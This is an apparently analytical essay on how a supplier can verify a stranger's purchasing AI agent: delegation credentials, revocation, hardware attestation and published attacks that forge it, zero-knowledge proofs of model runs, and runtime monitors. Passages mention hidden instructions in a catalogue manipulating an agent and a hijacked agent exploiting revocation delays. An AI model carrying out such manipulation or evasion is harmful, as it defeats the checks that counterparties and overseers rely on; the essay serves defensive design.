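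In *SPKI Certificate Theory*, Ellison, Frantz and colleagues developed a standard form for certificates whose main purpose is authorisation. SPKI later absorbed SDSI, a related system in which each participant defines its own names for others. Under SPKI's rules, a verifier can combine two certificates into one. If the manufacturer lets its purchasing agent pass on a permission, and the purchasing agent passes it to the sub-agent, the verifier treats the pair as a direct grant from the manufacturer to the sub-agent. This grant covers only the scope and validity period that the two certificates share. Both SPKI and the scope condition above prevent the purchasing agent from granting more authority than it has. If it wrote €20,000 into the second credential, the scope condition would reject the chain, while SPKI would reduce the sub-agent's limit to the purchasing agent's own limit of €15,000.

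Appel and Felten's *Proof-Carrying Authentication* (1999) shifts most of the work to the requester, which has to construct a formal proof that its request follows from the verifier's assumptions. The verifier only checks the proof. This allows a very expressive logic, because checking a finished proof is simple even though no algorithm can find a proof of every true statement in it.

In their example, Alice wants to read a file on Bob's server. Bob starts with three assumptions: Charlie is a trusted certification authority, a certain key is Charlie's, and Alice may read the file. Alice sends a signed request and a statement, signed by Charlie, that gives her public key. The proof first uses Charlie's signature and Bob's first two assumptions to establish which key is Alice's. Her signature then shows that the request is hers, and the third assumption permits it.

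This approach could help strangers whose systems use different formats. Appel and Felten express the rules of existing systems, including SPKI, as definitions and theorems in one logic. A server that knows only the basic logic can check a proof that combines statements from several of these systems. The supplier's agent would not need to know in advance how the manufacturer organises its delegations. It would still need a shared definition of "approved component", since the logic treats such phrases as symbols with no built-in meaning.

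However, the method does not reduce what the verifier has to know beforehand. Bob's assumptions play the role of *R*, and Alice cannot supply them. For the purchase, the supplier can replace the third assumption with the general rule that companies may commit their own money. It has no such rule to replace the first two, so it must already have chosen an authority and obtained that authority's real key.

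### Strangers who reveal credentials in turn

Alice also needs to know Bob's assumptions to build her proof, and Bob may not want to make public who is allowed to read his files. *A General and Flexible Access-Control System for the Web*, by Bauer, Schneider and Felten, extends the approach with a way to hide parts of the policy from unauthorised clients. Credentials can be sensitive too. The manufacturer may not want to show its licences and spending limits to a supplier it knows nothing about.

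Computer scientists developed automated trust negotiation for this situation in the early 2000s. Each party decides what it must see before it releases each of its sensitive credentials, and software then exchanges the credentials in turn. The purchase might go as follows:

1. The supplier's agent asks for a licence to buy regulated components.
2. The buyer's agent shows this licence only to accredited distributors, so it asks for evidence of accreditation.
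3. The supplier treats its accreditation as public, and its agent sends it.
4. The buyer's agent verifies the accreditation and sends the licence.
5. The supplier's agent verifies the licence and moves on to the order.

Under an eager strategy, each agent sends every credential whose release condition the other has met. This is simple, but it reveals credentials that the transaction does not need. A more cautious agent first asks what the other side requires and reveals only that, although the questions and answers may disclose something about each party's policy.

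Negotiation can also fail when both parties are qualified. If the supplier showed its accreditation only to licence holders, each agent would wait for the other after step 2.

Trust negotiation removes the need for a prior relationship, which is reading (a) of the claim by Tatipamula, Attermann and Cerf, but it still requires trust anchors. The buyer's agent has to recognise the accreditation body in step 4, and the supplier's agent has to recognise the licensing authority in step 5. The two companies can rely on different anchors, but each must already accept a body that has vouched for the other. Further rounds of negotiation help only if they eventually reach such a body.

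### Tokens that the verifier issued itself

The fifth condition cannot fail if the verifier itself issued c₀, as it does in many capability systems. A capability is an unforgeable token that refers to a resource and lets its holder use it. In an object-capability system, a program can use an object only if it has a reference to that object, which it gets by creating the object or by receiving the reference from a program that already has one. *Simple Public Key Certificate* (Ellison, Frantz and Thomas, 1997), an early SPKI draft, credits capabilities as a major inspiration.

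Appel and Felten describe a version that works across a network. A file server signs a statement that Alice may read a file. When Alice later sends a signed request together with this statement, the server can verify that it granted the permission itself, so no outside authority has to identify Alice.

The holder can also narrow some capabilities without contacting the issuer. One method uses a keyed hash function *H*, which computes a tag from a secret key and a message. Nobody can compute the tag without the key. A supplier with the secret key *K* could give the manufacturer a token containing the text m₀, "may order components", and the tag t₀ = *H*(*K*, m₀). To limit its sub-agent to 400 components, the manufacturer adds the text m₁, "at most 400", and computes t₁ = *H*(t₀, m₁). It gives the sub-agent both texts and t₁ but keeps t₀. The sub-agent can add more restrictions in the same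 way, but removing the limit would require t₀, which it cannot recover from t₁. The supplier uses *K* to recompute the tags and checks that the last one matches the sub-agent's. Google researchers published this design in 2014 and called the tokens macaroons.

For the purchase, the supplier must have issued the manufacturer's first token earlier, perhaps when the manufacturer opened an account. This is a problem because reading (a) excludes that prior relationship. The supplier could issue tokens to every newcomer on first contact, but then a token would give the supplier no information about the newcomer.

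Capabilities also cover only what the issuer controls. The supplier can grant access to its own stock and ordering system, but it cannot authorise anyone to spend the manufacturer's €12,000. The supplier may accept an order without proof of that authority if the agent pays in advance and nobody can reverse the payment. But to hold the manufacturer to a contract, it needs evidence from the manufacturer that the agent was authorised.

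### Designs for AI agents

South and colleagues build on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the protocols that let people sign in to one website with an account from another. The company that runs the account is the identity provider. Under their design, the supplier's agent would receive three signed tokens:

- a user token from the identity provider, with information about the person who delegates;
- an agent token, with an identifier for the agent and possibly its capabilities and known limitations;
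- a delegation token, which the person signs and which refers to the other two, states what the agent may do, and says when the permission expires or where to check for revocation.

One reason to separate the tokens is that a counterpart can only allow for an agent's limits if it knows about them. South and colleagues give the example of a physician's agent that logs in to a medical portal with ordinary credentials. The portal treats the agent as having a physician's full abilities and gives it a patient's complete records. The agent can only read text, so it makes a recommendation without considering a specialist's video assessment. A token stating this limitation would have allowed the portal to request human review.

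Any service that trusts the identity provider can verify the delegation. This makes the provider a trust anchor, and if services contact it to validate tokens, it may also learn which services an agent deals with. South and colleagues discuss verifiable credentials as an alternative, which the agent would present directly, disclosing only the facts needed for the transaction. However, systems based on these credentials would have to reproduce OpenID Connect's well-tested methods for renewing and revoking tokens and for restricting a token to one recipient. South and colleagues expect that combining the two approaches will often be the most practical option.

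Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, applies signed delegation to purchases, using signed permissions called mandates. In the original version, a user who is present signs a mandate for a specific basket of goods at a specific price. A user who will be absent signs an intent mandate beforehand, with conditions that the agent's purchase must meet. Another mandate signals to the payment network that an agent took part.

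A mandate for a specific basket names the seller and the total, which prevents one credential from being used to pay for two orders. The component purchase would need a mandate given in advance, because no person at the manufacturer approves each order. Such a mandate leaves the agent some freedom within its conditions, and an attacker who hijacks the agent gains both that freedom and the valid mandate.

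*InterSAGE* describes AP2 as a payment method that needs a separate layer to establish the parties' identities and the payer's authority. This understates what AP2's mandates provide, because a signed mandate is itself evidence of authority. But a merchant or payment company still needs something beyond the mandate to connect the signing key to a person or company.

InterSAGE covers the whole delegation chain. A Global Agent Registry signs an identity card for each agent, containing the agent's identifier, its public key and the maximum set of permissions it may ever use. When an agent requests a sub-agent, a protected software component called the kernel checks that the requested permissions are a subset of the parent's and that the chain is not too long. The kernel then generates a new key pair for the sub-agent, whose card cannot outlast the parent's. Revoking a card also invalidates all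 the cards below it.

Every verifier accepts the registry's key, so two strangers can pass the fifth condition if both have enrolled. The designers compare the registry to a certificate authority and acknowledge that an attacker who compromised it would cause catastrophic damage. Several registries would need agreements to recognise each other. In InterSAGE's peer-to-peer mode, each side separately consults the registry, although the designers describe the mode as requiring no trusted intermediary. The mode satisfies reading (a) but not reading (b), under which nobody consults a third party at the moment of action.

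In InterSAGE, a sub-agent always belongs to the same organisation as its parent, so the manufacturer's agent could not delegate part of the job to a freight company's agent. When two agents meet, InterSAGE limits the session to permissions that both of them have. This makes sense for agents that edit the same files, but in a sale the buyer's agent has permission to pay and the supplier's agent has permission to ship, so the rule, applied literally, allows neither. *InterSAGE* leaves formal verification, performance measurements and adversarial tests to later work, and its security argument assumes that the registry is honest and the kernel is intact.

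### Revocation and old information

Revocation is harder to check than the other conditions because the agent has no reason to pass on a revocation notice. In PolicyMaker, an additional credential can only increase what its holder may do, so an agent gains nothing by hiding one, and the verifier refuses the order if a credential is missing. But an agent can gain by hiding a revocation notice, because the verifier accepts the order if it never receives the notice.

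A verifier can store the result of a revocation check for a while instead of repeating the check for every action. Suppose the supplier's agent stores it for one hour and the buyer's agent carries out 20 actions a minute. If the manufacturer revokes the credential just after a check, the buyer's agent can complete 20 × 60 = 1,200 more actions before the supplier notices. If each is a €12,000 order and nobody keeps a running total, the orders add up to €14.4 million. An employee who places three orders an hour could do far less damage in that time, so a storage period that is reasonable for people may be much too long for agents.

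An agent whose authority is revoked at a random time would have, on average, another half hour to act, enough for 600 actions. An agent that deals with many suppliers can get longer by favouring those that checked most recently. *InterSAGE* describes revocation as instant for a whole tree of sub-agents, which is true at the registry, but it also proposes that kernels store the registry's answers and receive notices of revocation. A supplier that stores a card will accept it until the notice arrives, so an attacker can gain time by blocking the notice.

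Revoking everything below a card can also remove access that should remain. If two departments have separately authorised the same sub-agent and only one withdraws its permission, the sub-agent should still be able to work for the other. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a design called VERA that revokes individual links instead, so a shared agent keeps its access as long as at least one independent path of authorisation remains valid.

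The usual reply to outdated information is to issue credentials that expire quickly. The manufacturer then revokes a permission simply by not renewing it, and the supplier needs only a clock. For an agent that carries out 20 actions a minute, the trade-off looks like this:

| Credential lifetime | Most actions after the manufacturer stops renewing | Renewals per agent per day |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 28,800 | 1 |
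| 1 hour | 1,200 | 24 |
| 5 minutes | 100 | 288 |
| 1 minute | 20 | 1,440 |

A manufacturer whose 1,000 agents use five-minute credentials would have to issue 288,000 a day. It would also have to keep its signing key available around the clock, which makes the key easier to steal, and if its issuing system failed for more than five minutes, all its agents would have to stop. The supplier would reject every credential as expired if its clock were six minutes fast. Appel and Felten allow for this with signed statements about how far two clocks may differ.

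The manufacturer has to keep the purchasing agent's credential short-lived, as well as the sub-agent's. If the purchasing agent's credential lasts a year, an attacker who controls that agent can keep renewing the sub-agent's credential, even if it expires after five minutes.

A manufacturer can get a similar effect with long-lived credentials if its agent attaches a recent signed statement that the credential is still valid. Appel and Felten show that revocation lists can work in much the same way if each list is valid only briefly, which approaches an online check but requires more frequent updates. With either method, the supplier's agent need not contact anyone, and the manufacturer can issue the updates itself. Fresh evidence of delegated authority is therefore compatible with reading (b). However, the evidence always dates from slightly before the action, so "valid at the moment of action"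 can only mean valid as of a few minutes or seconds ago.

The supplier also has to decide what its agent should do when no recent evidence is available. If it refuses the order, a failure in the manufacturer's systems stops legitimate trade. If it accepts, someone who has taken over a revoked agent can get an order through just by blocking the fresh evidence. The supplier could base the rule on the order's value, accepting hour-old evidence for a €30 sample but requiring a new statement for a €12,000 order.

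## Proving what software produced the action

The identity and authority checks both pass even if an attacker has taken over the manufacturer's agent. Attestation of the execution environment, the third property in the ACM post by Tatipamula, Attermann and Cerf, is meant to show whether the approved software is still running.

A model's name is weak evidence, because whoever runs the software can make it report any name. A hash of the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its answers, is a more reliable identifier. But the hash changes completely if an operator rounds the weights to save memory, even if the answers hardly change. It also changes if somebody retrains the model to favour one supplier, and nobody can tell from the new hash which of the two happened.

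The supplier's agent would look for evidence that a program with weights *W* turned input *x* into output *y*. That evidence can come from the chip that ran the program, a mathematical proof, or other people who rerun the program.

### Evidence from the hardware

Some processors can run software in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area that the rest of the machine, including its operating system, should not be able to read or change. Intel's SGX protects individual programs, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines. NVIDIA offers a similar feature for the graphics processors (GPUs) that usually run AI models. Cloud customers use TEEs to hide their data from the company that owns the servers. A TEE can also sign a statement that it ran the code the customer wanted, as Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains. Engineers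 call this remote attestation. In the purchase, it would work roughly as follows:

1. When the buyer's agent starts, trusted firmware computes a hash of the code and data that the machine loads. This hash is the measurement, *m*.
2. The supplier's agent sends a nonce.
3. The buyer's agent asks for a quote, a report that contains *m* and a short field *d* that the agent fills in itself. It sets *d* to a hash of the nonce and its own public key.
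4. The machine signs *m* and *d* with an attestation key that belongs to this machine alone.
5. The supplier's agent follows a chain of certificates from the attestation key to the chip manufacturer's root key. It also checks that the manufacturer has not revoked the certificates and considers the machine's firmware current.
6. It recomputes *d* and confirms that *m* is in *A*, its set of approved measurements.

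Step 5 makes the chip manufacturer a trust anchor. According to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), SGX and TDX attestation both depend on a single component that Intel has signed. Intel also decides what counts as current. When a component needs a security update, Intel starts a process that lets verifiers see whether a machine has the update (Intel, *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation*). Even a fully updated machine may not get the best status, "UpToDate", because Intel also considers its configuration.

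Two companies that have never dealt with each other can both accept Intel's key, so attestation fits reading (a). It can also fit reading (b), because the supplier's agent can store Intel's certificates and revocation lists in advance and not have to contact anyone when the order arrives.

Step 6 is harder for strangers, because the supplier has no way of knowing what the manufacturer's purchasing software should hash to. If the manufacturer publishes the source code, the supplier can build the program and compute the measurement, but it then has to judge whether the program is any good. Otherwise the manufacturer can sign a statement that *m* is its approved version. This would help the supplier detect an intruder who has replaced the software, but it offers no protection against a dishonest manufacturer. An independent certifier could vouch for the software instead, but it would then be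 another trust anchor. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes certification for claims about a particular running agent, such as which tools it can access and how much autonomy it has.

The quote may also leave out the model. The measurement covers what the machine loads at startup, and the weights are often loaded later, so the measured program has to hash them and reject a file with the wrong hash. Many agents send their prompts to a model run by another company. The quote from the agent's machine then covers only the program that sent the prompt, and the model company would have to supply its own quote for the model.

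### Forged and borrowed quotes

An attacker who obtains one attestation key can write any measurement into a quote and sign it. In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, that threaten these keys if the attacker has physical access to the server. Intel confirmed that Battering RAM and WireTap can both be used to obtain SGX attestation keys. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the equipment cost less than $50 for Battering RAM and about $1,000 for WireTap.

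For TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues spent under $1,000 to extract keys from Intel machines with "UpToDate" status. They could then sign SGX and TDX quotes for software that ran without protection. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation check by presenting another computer's attestation as their own, while running an interface for a language model outside any TEE. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, one of their forged quotes contained nonsensical measurements and still verified at Intel's highest trust level.

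Each machine has its own key, so a thief who steals one key can't sign for other machines. But a verifier can't tell from a quote whether a thief signed it, as the test-equipment maker Keysight (2025) points out. If the supplier accepts quotes from any genuine Intel machine, its security depends on the least protected one.

The chip makers replied that they don't promise to prevent physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) maintains the company's earlier position, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) rules out mitigations for the same reason. NVIDIA also acknowledged the problem, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*.

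After the TEE.fail researchers built a bot that used a stolen but genuine key to produce false quotes, Intel updated its revocation lists so that verifiers would reject them. A sample verification tool that came with the bot kept accepting the quotes because it used an old copy of the list. It also helped Intel that the researchers had announced what they had done, which a thief would not do.

The makers' position is more reasonable for a cloud data centre, where guards and locked rooms keep most attackers away from the servers. It suits the purchase badly because the manufacturer may own the machine that produces the evidence about its agent. The party that the supplier wants to check would then have physical access to that machine. Chuang and colleagues found the same mismatch in blockchain networks that admit anyone with a valid attestation quote. The WireTap researchers, whom the forum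 post quotes, recommend that such networks stop letting arbitrary parties join as trusted nodes.

Some of these networks are starting to check that a machine is in a secure data centre, or to accept only individual processors on a list. The supplier could do the same, but it would have to trust whoever runs the data centre or keeps the list, and reject an agent that runs on the manufacturer's own premises.

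A newer attack produces false quotes without stealing a key. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (September 2026) described a device, built from about $159 worth of parts, that interferes with a server's memory. On Intel TDX, they started their own virtual machine and replaced its recorded measurement with that of a legitimate one. The machine then issued a valid quote containing the false measurement. TDX's stronger memory-protection mode did not prevent this. Intel and AMD again said the attack fell outside their threat models, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

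Some attacks on AMD's attestation need only software, so AMD cannot dismiss them as physical attacks. Tom's Hardware reports that researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed one in April 2026, called Fabricked, that lets a malicious cloud host forge AMD attestation reports. *Mior* (2026) describes another with the same result. Both defeat SEV-SNP's main purpose, which is to protect a virtual machine from its host.

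A genuine quote can also come from the wrong machine. TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, normally uses a certificate to show which server has answered. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026), in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, examined two designs that send attestation evidence instead. The evidence shows what software the server runs, but an attacker can divert the client to a different server.

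In a related attack, the attacker relays evidence from a genuine machine while the client connects to a malicious one. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) analysed seven ways of tying the evidence to a connection during setup and found that none prevented such relays. It recommends attesting after the connection is established. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that affected systems include Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp.

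These results assume a strong attacker, who may have obtained a temporary private key from the genuine machine. The same assumption matters for step 3 above, where an order signed with the agent's private key appears to come from the attested software because the quote contains the matching public key. The chip signs whatever the agent puts in *d*, so valid evidence does not establish that nobody else has the private key, as Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues note.

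### Proofs of the computation

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a model produced an output without revealing the model's weights or relying on the machine that ran it. The method has four parts:

1. Commitment. The developer publishes *C* = Commit(*W*, *r*), where *r* is a random number. *C* does not reveal the weights, but the developer cannot later claim that it stands for different ones.
2. Constraints. Software translates the model into equations between whole numbers. If part of the model multiplies two inputs by weights and adds the results, the equation is *z* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. For functions that are awkward to write this way, such as exponentials, the software can use a table of permitted inputs and outputs.
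3. Proof. The operator runs the model and computes *π*, which shows that it knows some *W* and *r* that match *C* and satisfy all the equations between *x* and *y*.
4. Check. The verifier computes Verify(*C*, *x*, *y*, *π*) and accepts the output if the result is "true".

Checking a model's computation can take much less work than repeating it. A language model mostly multiplies large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose someone claims that the product of two matrices *A* and *B*, each with 4,096 rows and columns, is *D*. Recomputing the product in the usual way takes about 69 billion (4,096³) multiplications. The verifier can instead choose a random column of numbers *v* and test whether *A*(*Bv*) = *Dv*, which takes about 50 million. If the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime *p*, a wrong *D* passes with probability at most 1/*p*. Proof systems for language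 models build on related shortcuts, and the verifier doesn't need to see the matrices.

Producing the proof takes a lot of computation. In 2024, Sun, Li and Zhang reported that their system zkLLM proved a run of a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes on a GPU. The proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes and took a few seconds to check. The run covered 2,048 tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. A model does about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so the run itself takes 2 × 13 billion × 2,048, or about 53 trillion operations. A data-centre GPU can do that in less than a second, so proving took roughly a thousand times as long as running the model, or more.

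Proof systems have improved since then, and a newer one would probably narrow the gap. But leading models are now much larger than 13 billion parameters, and an agent may call its model many times for one order. If the purchasing agent made 30 calls of this size while comparing suppliers, proving them one after another at 15 minutes each would take seven and a half hours. The manufacturer could prove only the final call, but the supplier would then have no evidence about the earlier calls that shaped it.

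The proof holds even if the chip maker is untrustworthy, and physical access to the computer does not help an attacker forge a proof. The verifier relies on the mathematics and on the software that generated the equations. If that software omits an equation, a false output may pass verification. Some proof systems also begin with a setup that creates secret values, and anyone who kept those values could forge proofs.

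The verifier must still learn from someone that *C* belongs to the approved model. An operator that chooses *C* can alter the model, commit to the altered version, and then give a valid proof that this version produced the order. The developer of a well-known model could publish *C* under its own domain name, which would make the developer a trust anchor.

### Running the model again

The supplier could also check the output by repeating the computation. It would need the weights, the full input and the settings of the original run, including any random numbers used to choose the model's words. This is possible with a model whose weights are public. A company that keeps its weights secret would have to let outsiders run the model, and the manufacturer would have to reveal its prompts, which might contain its spending limit and other suppliers' quotes.

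Even then, an honest rerun may give a different answer. Computers round the results of decimal arithmetic, so the order of operations can change the result. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding, while 1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 1. GPUs may add numbers in a different order depending on the hardware, the software version and how many other requests they are processing at once. The differences are usually tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and everything after that word may then differ.

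In 2025, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent the same prompt to a large open model 1,000 times, with settings that should always select the most likely word, and got 80 different answers. After they rewrote the calculations so that the number of simultaneous requests no longer affected the output, all 1,000 answers were identical. The improved version of their software took 42 seconds to run a test that had previously taken 26 seconds.

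Checkers who cannot require identical software can compare the model's internal values and accept differences within a chosen tolerance. The tolerance must be wide enough to avoid rejecting honest operators with different GPUs, but a wide tolerance may let an operator substitute a lower-precision version of the model that takes less compute.

The supplier can avoid repeating every computation itself by appointing a group of checkers and accepting the majority's result, although one party may secretly control several of the checkers. It can also accept a result provisionally and give anyone a fixed period to challenge it, as some blockchain systems do. The operator usually leaves a deposit that it loses if a challenge succeeds. ERC-8004, a proposed Ethereum standard for agents, includes a planned validation registry that could record the results of such checks.

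When one side challenges a result, a judge can settle the dispute by repeating one step of the computation instead of the whole run. Each side records hashes of the computation's state along the way, and they first compare the hashes at the midpoint. If these match, the disagreement lies in the second half; otherwise, it lies in the first. They keep halving the disputed part until one step remains, which the judge repeats. A trillion steps require about 40 rounds. This works only if two honest runs agree exactly, because otherwise a difference would not show that somebody cheated.

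At least one honest party also has to repeat the run without knowing whether anything is wrong. If a repeat costs €1 and exposing a false result earns €500, checking pays only when more than one result in 500 is false. If the checkers are so effective that only one result in 10,000 is false, checking loses money, the checkers stop, and cheating becomes safe again. Some designs insert false results so that checkers have a steady income.

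The challenge period has to be long enough for someone to notice a false result and respond, even if an attacker tries to block the challenge. On some large Ethereum-based networks, it is about a week. The manufacturer's production may stop if the supplier waits that long to ship the 400 components, but a supplier that ships at once may learn of a fraud when the goods are already in transit. If the supplier has the weights, it can repeat the run itself, which avoids most of this delay and the need for an outside checker.

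### The approved model can still place the wrong order

Suppose the manufacturer's agent runs in an untampered TEE, a zero-knowledge proof covers every model call, and an independent checker gets exactly the same output. The agent orders 400 of the component because a catalogue wrongly lists it as approved for the destination market. The order is still unlawful, even though all the evidence is valid.

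The evidence identifies the input but does not establish that it is true. The catalogue might be out of date, or someone might have hidden instructions in it to manipulate the agent. Even with an accurate catalogue, the model might overlook the approval requirement. A hash shows that this is the version the manufacturer approved, but not that the manufacturer tested it properly. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues similarly recommend treating attestation for AI agents as one input into governance, because control over an agent also depends on its authority, who is responsible for it, and whether anyone can still intervene.

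An operator can also choose which run to present. Suppose the supplier asks for the opinion of an approved compliance model, and that model wrongly clears the component in 5% of runs. A manufacturer that runs it 50 times has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of getting at least one favourable answer. It can then submit that answer with a genuine quote or proof and never mention the others. The supplier can make this harder by choosing the run's random numbers, but the manufacturer could still reword the question and try again unless the supplier also fixes the wording.

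## Proving that the action follows the rules

The manufacturer could keep asking the compliance model until it got a favourable answer, because each answer was only an opinion. A formal proof is valid only if every step follows from the stated rules, and trying again does not make a false statement provable. If the buyer's agent could attach such a proof to its order, the supplier could check policy compliance, the fourth property in the ACM post by Tatipamula, Attermann and Cerf, without trusting the buyer. Computer scientists have attached similar proofs to programs since the 1990s.

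### Proof-carrying code

The kernel, the core of an operating system, can read and change almost everything on the computer, so running a stranger's program inside it is dangerous. The kernel could accept only programs signed by developers it trusts, but those developers sometimes make mistakes. It could also check each memory access while the program runs, but this slows the program. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) proposed that the sender attach a proof that the program obeys the kernel's rules. They called this proof-carrying code.

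In one of their examples, the kernel keeps a table with an entry for each user's process. An entry consists of a tag and a data word. A visiting program may read both parts of its own entry, but it may change the data word only if the tag is not zero, and it must not touch the other entries. The method works as follows:

1. The kernel's designer publishes these rules in formal logic.
2. The sender's software goes through the program one instruction at a time and computes a formula called the verification condition. If the formula is provable, the program cannot break the rules.
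3. The sender proves the formula and sends the proof along with the program.
4. The kernel computes the formula again from the program it received and checks that the proof establishes it.
5. The kernel runs the program, as often as it likes, without further checks.

If somebody changes the program in transit, the kernel will usually compute a different formula in step 4, and the old proof will fail. If the proof still succeeds, the changed program is safe too.

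Necula and Lee tried the method on packet filters, small programs that select which network messages to pass on. Each program's proof had to be checked only once, which took one to three milliseconds, and the filters ran faster than those produced by the other safe methods in the comparison. Software found all the proofs automatically, but the filters had no loops, and Necula and Lee considered automating proofs one of the most serious obstacles to wider use.

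The receiver has to trust little more than a simple proof checker and the soundness of its own rules, as Necula explains in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997). It needs no certificate authority, chip maker or earlier contact with the sender, so the method satisfies even reading (c) of "without", under which the two parties share no trust anchor.

An order for components is a harder case. The kernel's designer writes the rules to protect the kernel, and everything the rules mention is in the program or the kernel's memory. The rules that the purchase broke came from the manufacturer's compliance department and a foreign regulator, and they concern a physical part and a market that the supplier's computer cannot inspect. Proof-carrying authentication, which applies the same idea to permissions, has a similar difficulty because the receiver must already know somebody's real key.

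Proof-carrying code also covers everything a program could do, but nobody has a practical way to prove that a large language model will never place an unlawful order. A more realistic approach is to monitor the agent and stop it before it breaks a rule.

### Rules that a monitor can enforce

Fred Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if it sees only the steps of the current run and can only halt the program. Firewalls and most access controls in operating systems work this way. Schneider showed that such a monitor can enforce a rule only if three conditions hold:

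1. Whether a run is acceptable depends on that run alone.
2. Once the steps so far are unacceptable, no later step can make them acceptable.
3. Every unacceptable run becomes unacceptable after a finite number of steps.

Rules of this kind are called safety properties. The term is narrower than everyday "safety" and means that some specified bad thing never happens. Let *G* be the set of acceptable runs, and let *s*[..*i*] be the first *i* steps of a run *s*. Then *G* is a safety property if

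*s* ∉ *G* ⇒ ∃*i* ∀*t*: *s*[..*i*]*t* ∉ *G*.

In words, every unacceptable run reaches a point after which no continuation *t* can rescue it.

"Never ship a regulated component without a licence" is a safety property. The supplier's monitor needs only two states for each order. An order starts in "no licence" and moves to "licence verified" when the buyer's licence passes the check. The monitor stops the supplier's agent from shipping any order still in "no licence". The supplier can run this monitor on its own computers and needs only the licence from the buyer.

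The monitor works only if its definition of "ship" covers every way goods can leave the warehouse. Schneider gives the example of a rule against sending messages after reading a file, where a program may have many ways to send a message, some obscure. If the supplier's staff send free samples through a separate system, the monitor will not detect them.

No finite record can show that a supplier has broken the rule "a supplier that cancels a paid order must eventually refund the buyer". A supplier that hasn't refunded the buyer after 30 days, or even 300, could still do so the next day. Schneider discusses a similar case in which a customer pays for a service. A monitor can prevent the provider from doing anything else until it has served the customer, but it cannot guarantee the service, because the provider may do nothing.

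If the rule requires a refund within 14 days, anyone with reliable payment records can check on day 15 whether the supplier broke it. With this deadline, the rule is a safety property, but a monitor still cannot enforce it by halting the supplier's agent, because the deadline would pass anyway. Schneider makes the same point about a limit on how many seconds a user may have to wait for a resource. If the supplier missed the deadline, the buyer would have conclusive evidence of a breach but would not have the refund. A monitor that controlled the supplier's funds could pay the refund itself on day 14, but the supplier would then have to trust whoever ran the monitor.

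### Rules that compare several runs

Suppose the law forbids the supplier from basing its prices on a buyer's nationality. The manufacturer's agent receives a quote of €30 per component. Even a complete and accurate record of this exchange does not show what the supplier would have charged a buyer from another country.

Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, developed a theory of such rules. An ordinary rule can be described as a set of acceptable runs, and a system complies if all its runs belong to that set. A hyperproperty is a set of acceptable systems, where each system is represented by all the runs it can produce. If *T* contains all possible runs of the supplier's pricing system, the rule about nationality could be written as:

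for all *t*, *t*′ ∈ *T*: if order(*t*) = order(*t*′), then price(*t*) = price(*t*′).

Here, order(*t*) includes the quantity, the date and anything else that may legitimately affect the price, but not nationality. Computer security uses the same kind of comparison. Finkbeiner explains in *Temporal Hyperproperties* that one can find out whether a program leaks a secret by comparing its outputs for different values of the secret.

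Two runs are enough to expose a violation, for example if the supplier charges one buyer €30 and another €34 for identical orders. But matching quotes do not prove compliance, because the supplier may treat the next buyer differently. A buyer could send two agents that claim different nationalities, but it would need credible credentials for both, and the supplier's stock might change between requests. A regulator with access to the supplier's records could compare far more quotes.

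Somebody has to analyse the pricing system itself to establish compliance. If the system is a short conventional program, a proof might show that nationality never affects the price, and attestation could show that this program produced the quote. The proof would be much harder if a language model negotiated the price, because the model could infer the buyer's nationality from an address or a turn of phrase.

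The supplier could also adopt a stricter rule that is easier to check. Schneider notes that a monitor which enforces a stricter rule also enforces the original one, but may forbid harmless behaviour. If the supplier publishes a price list based only on quantity, each buyer can compare its quote with the list, but the supplier can no longer negotiate. The buyers must also be sure they all see the same list, because the supplier could send a different signed list to each country. They could compare copies or look the list up in a public register.

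A program can break a rule even when the design it implements has been certified to follow it. Suppose a weaker rule lets the supplier vary its prices as long as the same range is possible for every nationality. A design that permits any price from €28 to €32 for every buyer complies. A program that charges domestic buyers €28 and foreign buyers €32 stays within that range but breaks the rule. Clarkson and Schneider give a similar example with a secret bit. Rules about single runs do not have this problem, because removing some of a system's possible runs never creates a violation.

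### What a signed certificate leaves open

Checking even a simple rule, such as "never order a part that lacks approval", requires reliable information about whether the part is approved. A program on a blockchain cannot observe the outside world, so it depends on a source, called an oracle, to report the facts. Blockchain developers call this dependence the oracle problem. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (Zhu, Li et al., 2026), a survey otherwise favourable to the technology, acknowledges that a blockchain cannot determine whether retrieved information is true. It can preserve a record of where the information came from.

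For the purchase, a proof might show that a certificate signed with a particular key lists this part number as approved for the destination market. The part could still lack approval if the signer was careless or dishonest, or if the regulator has since withdrawn approval.

How much this matters depends on who signed the certificate. Approval is the regulator's decision, so a recent statement signed by the regulator nearly settles the question. A statement signed by the supplier is only a claim by a company that wants to make a sale. Even the regulator can be wrong about whether the part contains lead, because its signature doesn't change what the part is made of. A statement about a part number also doesn't show that the boxes contain that part.

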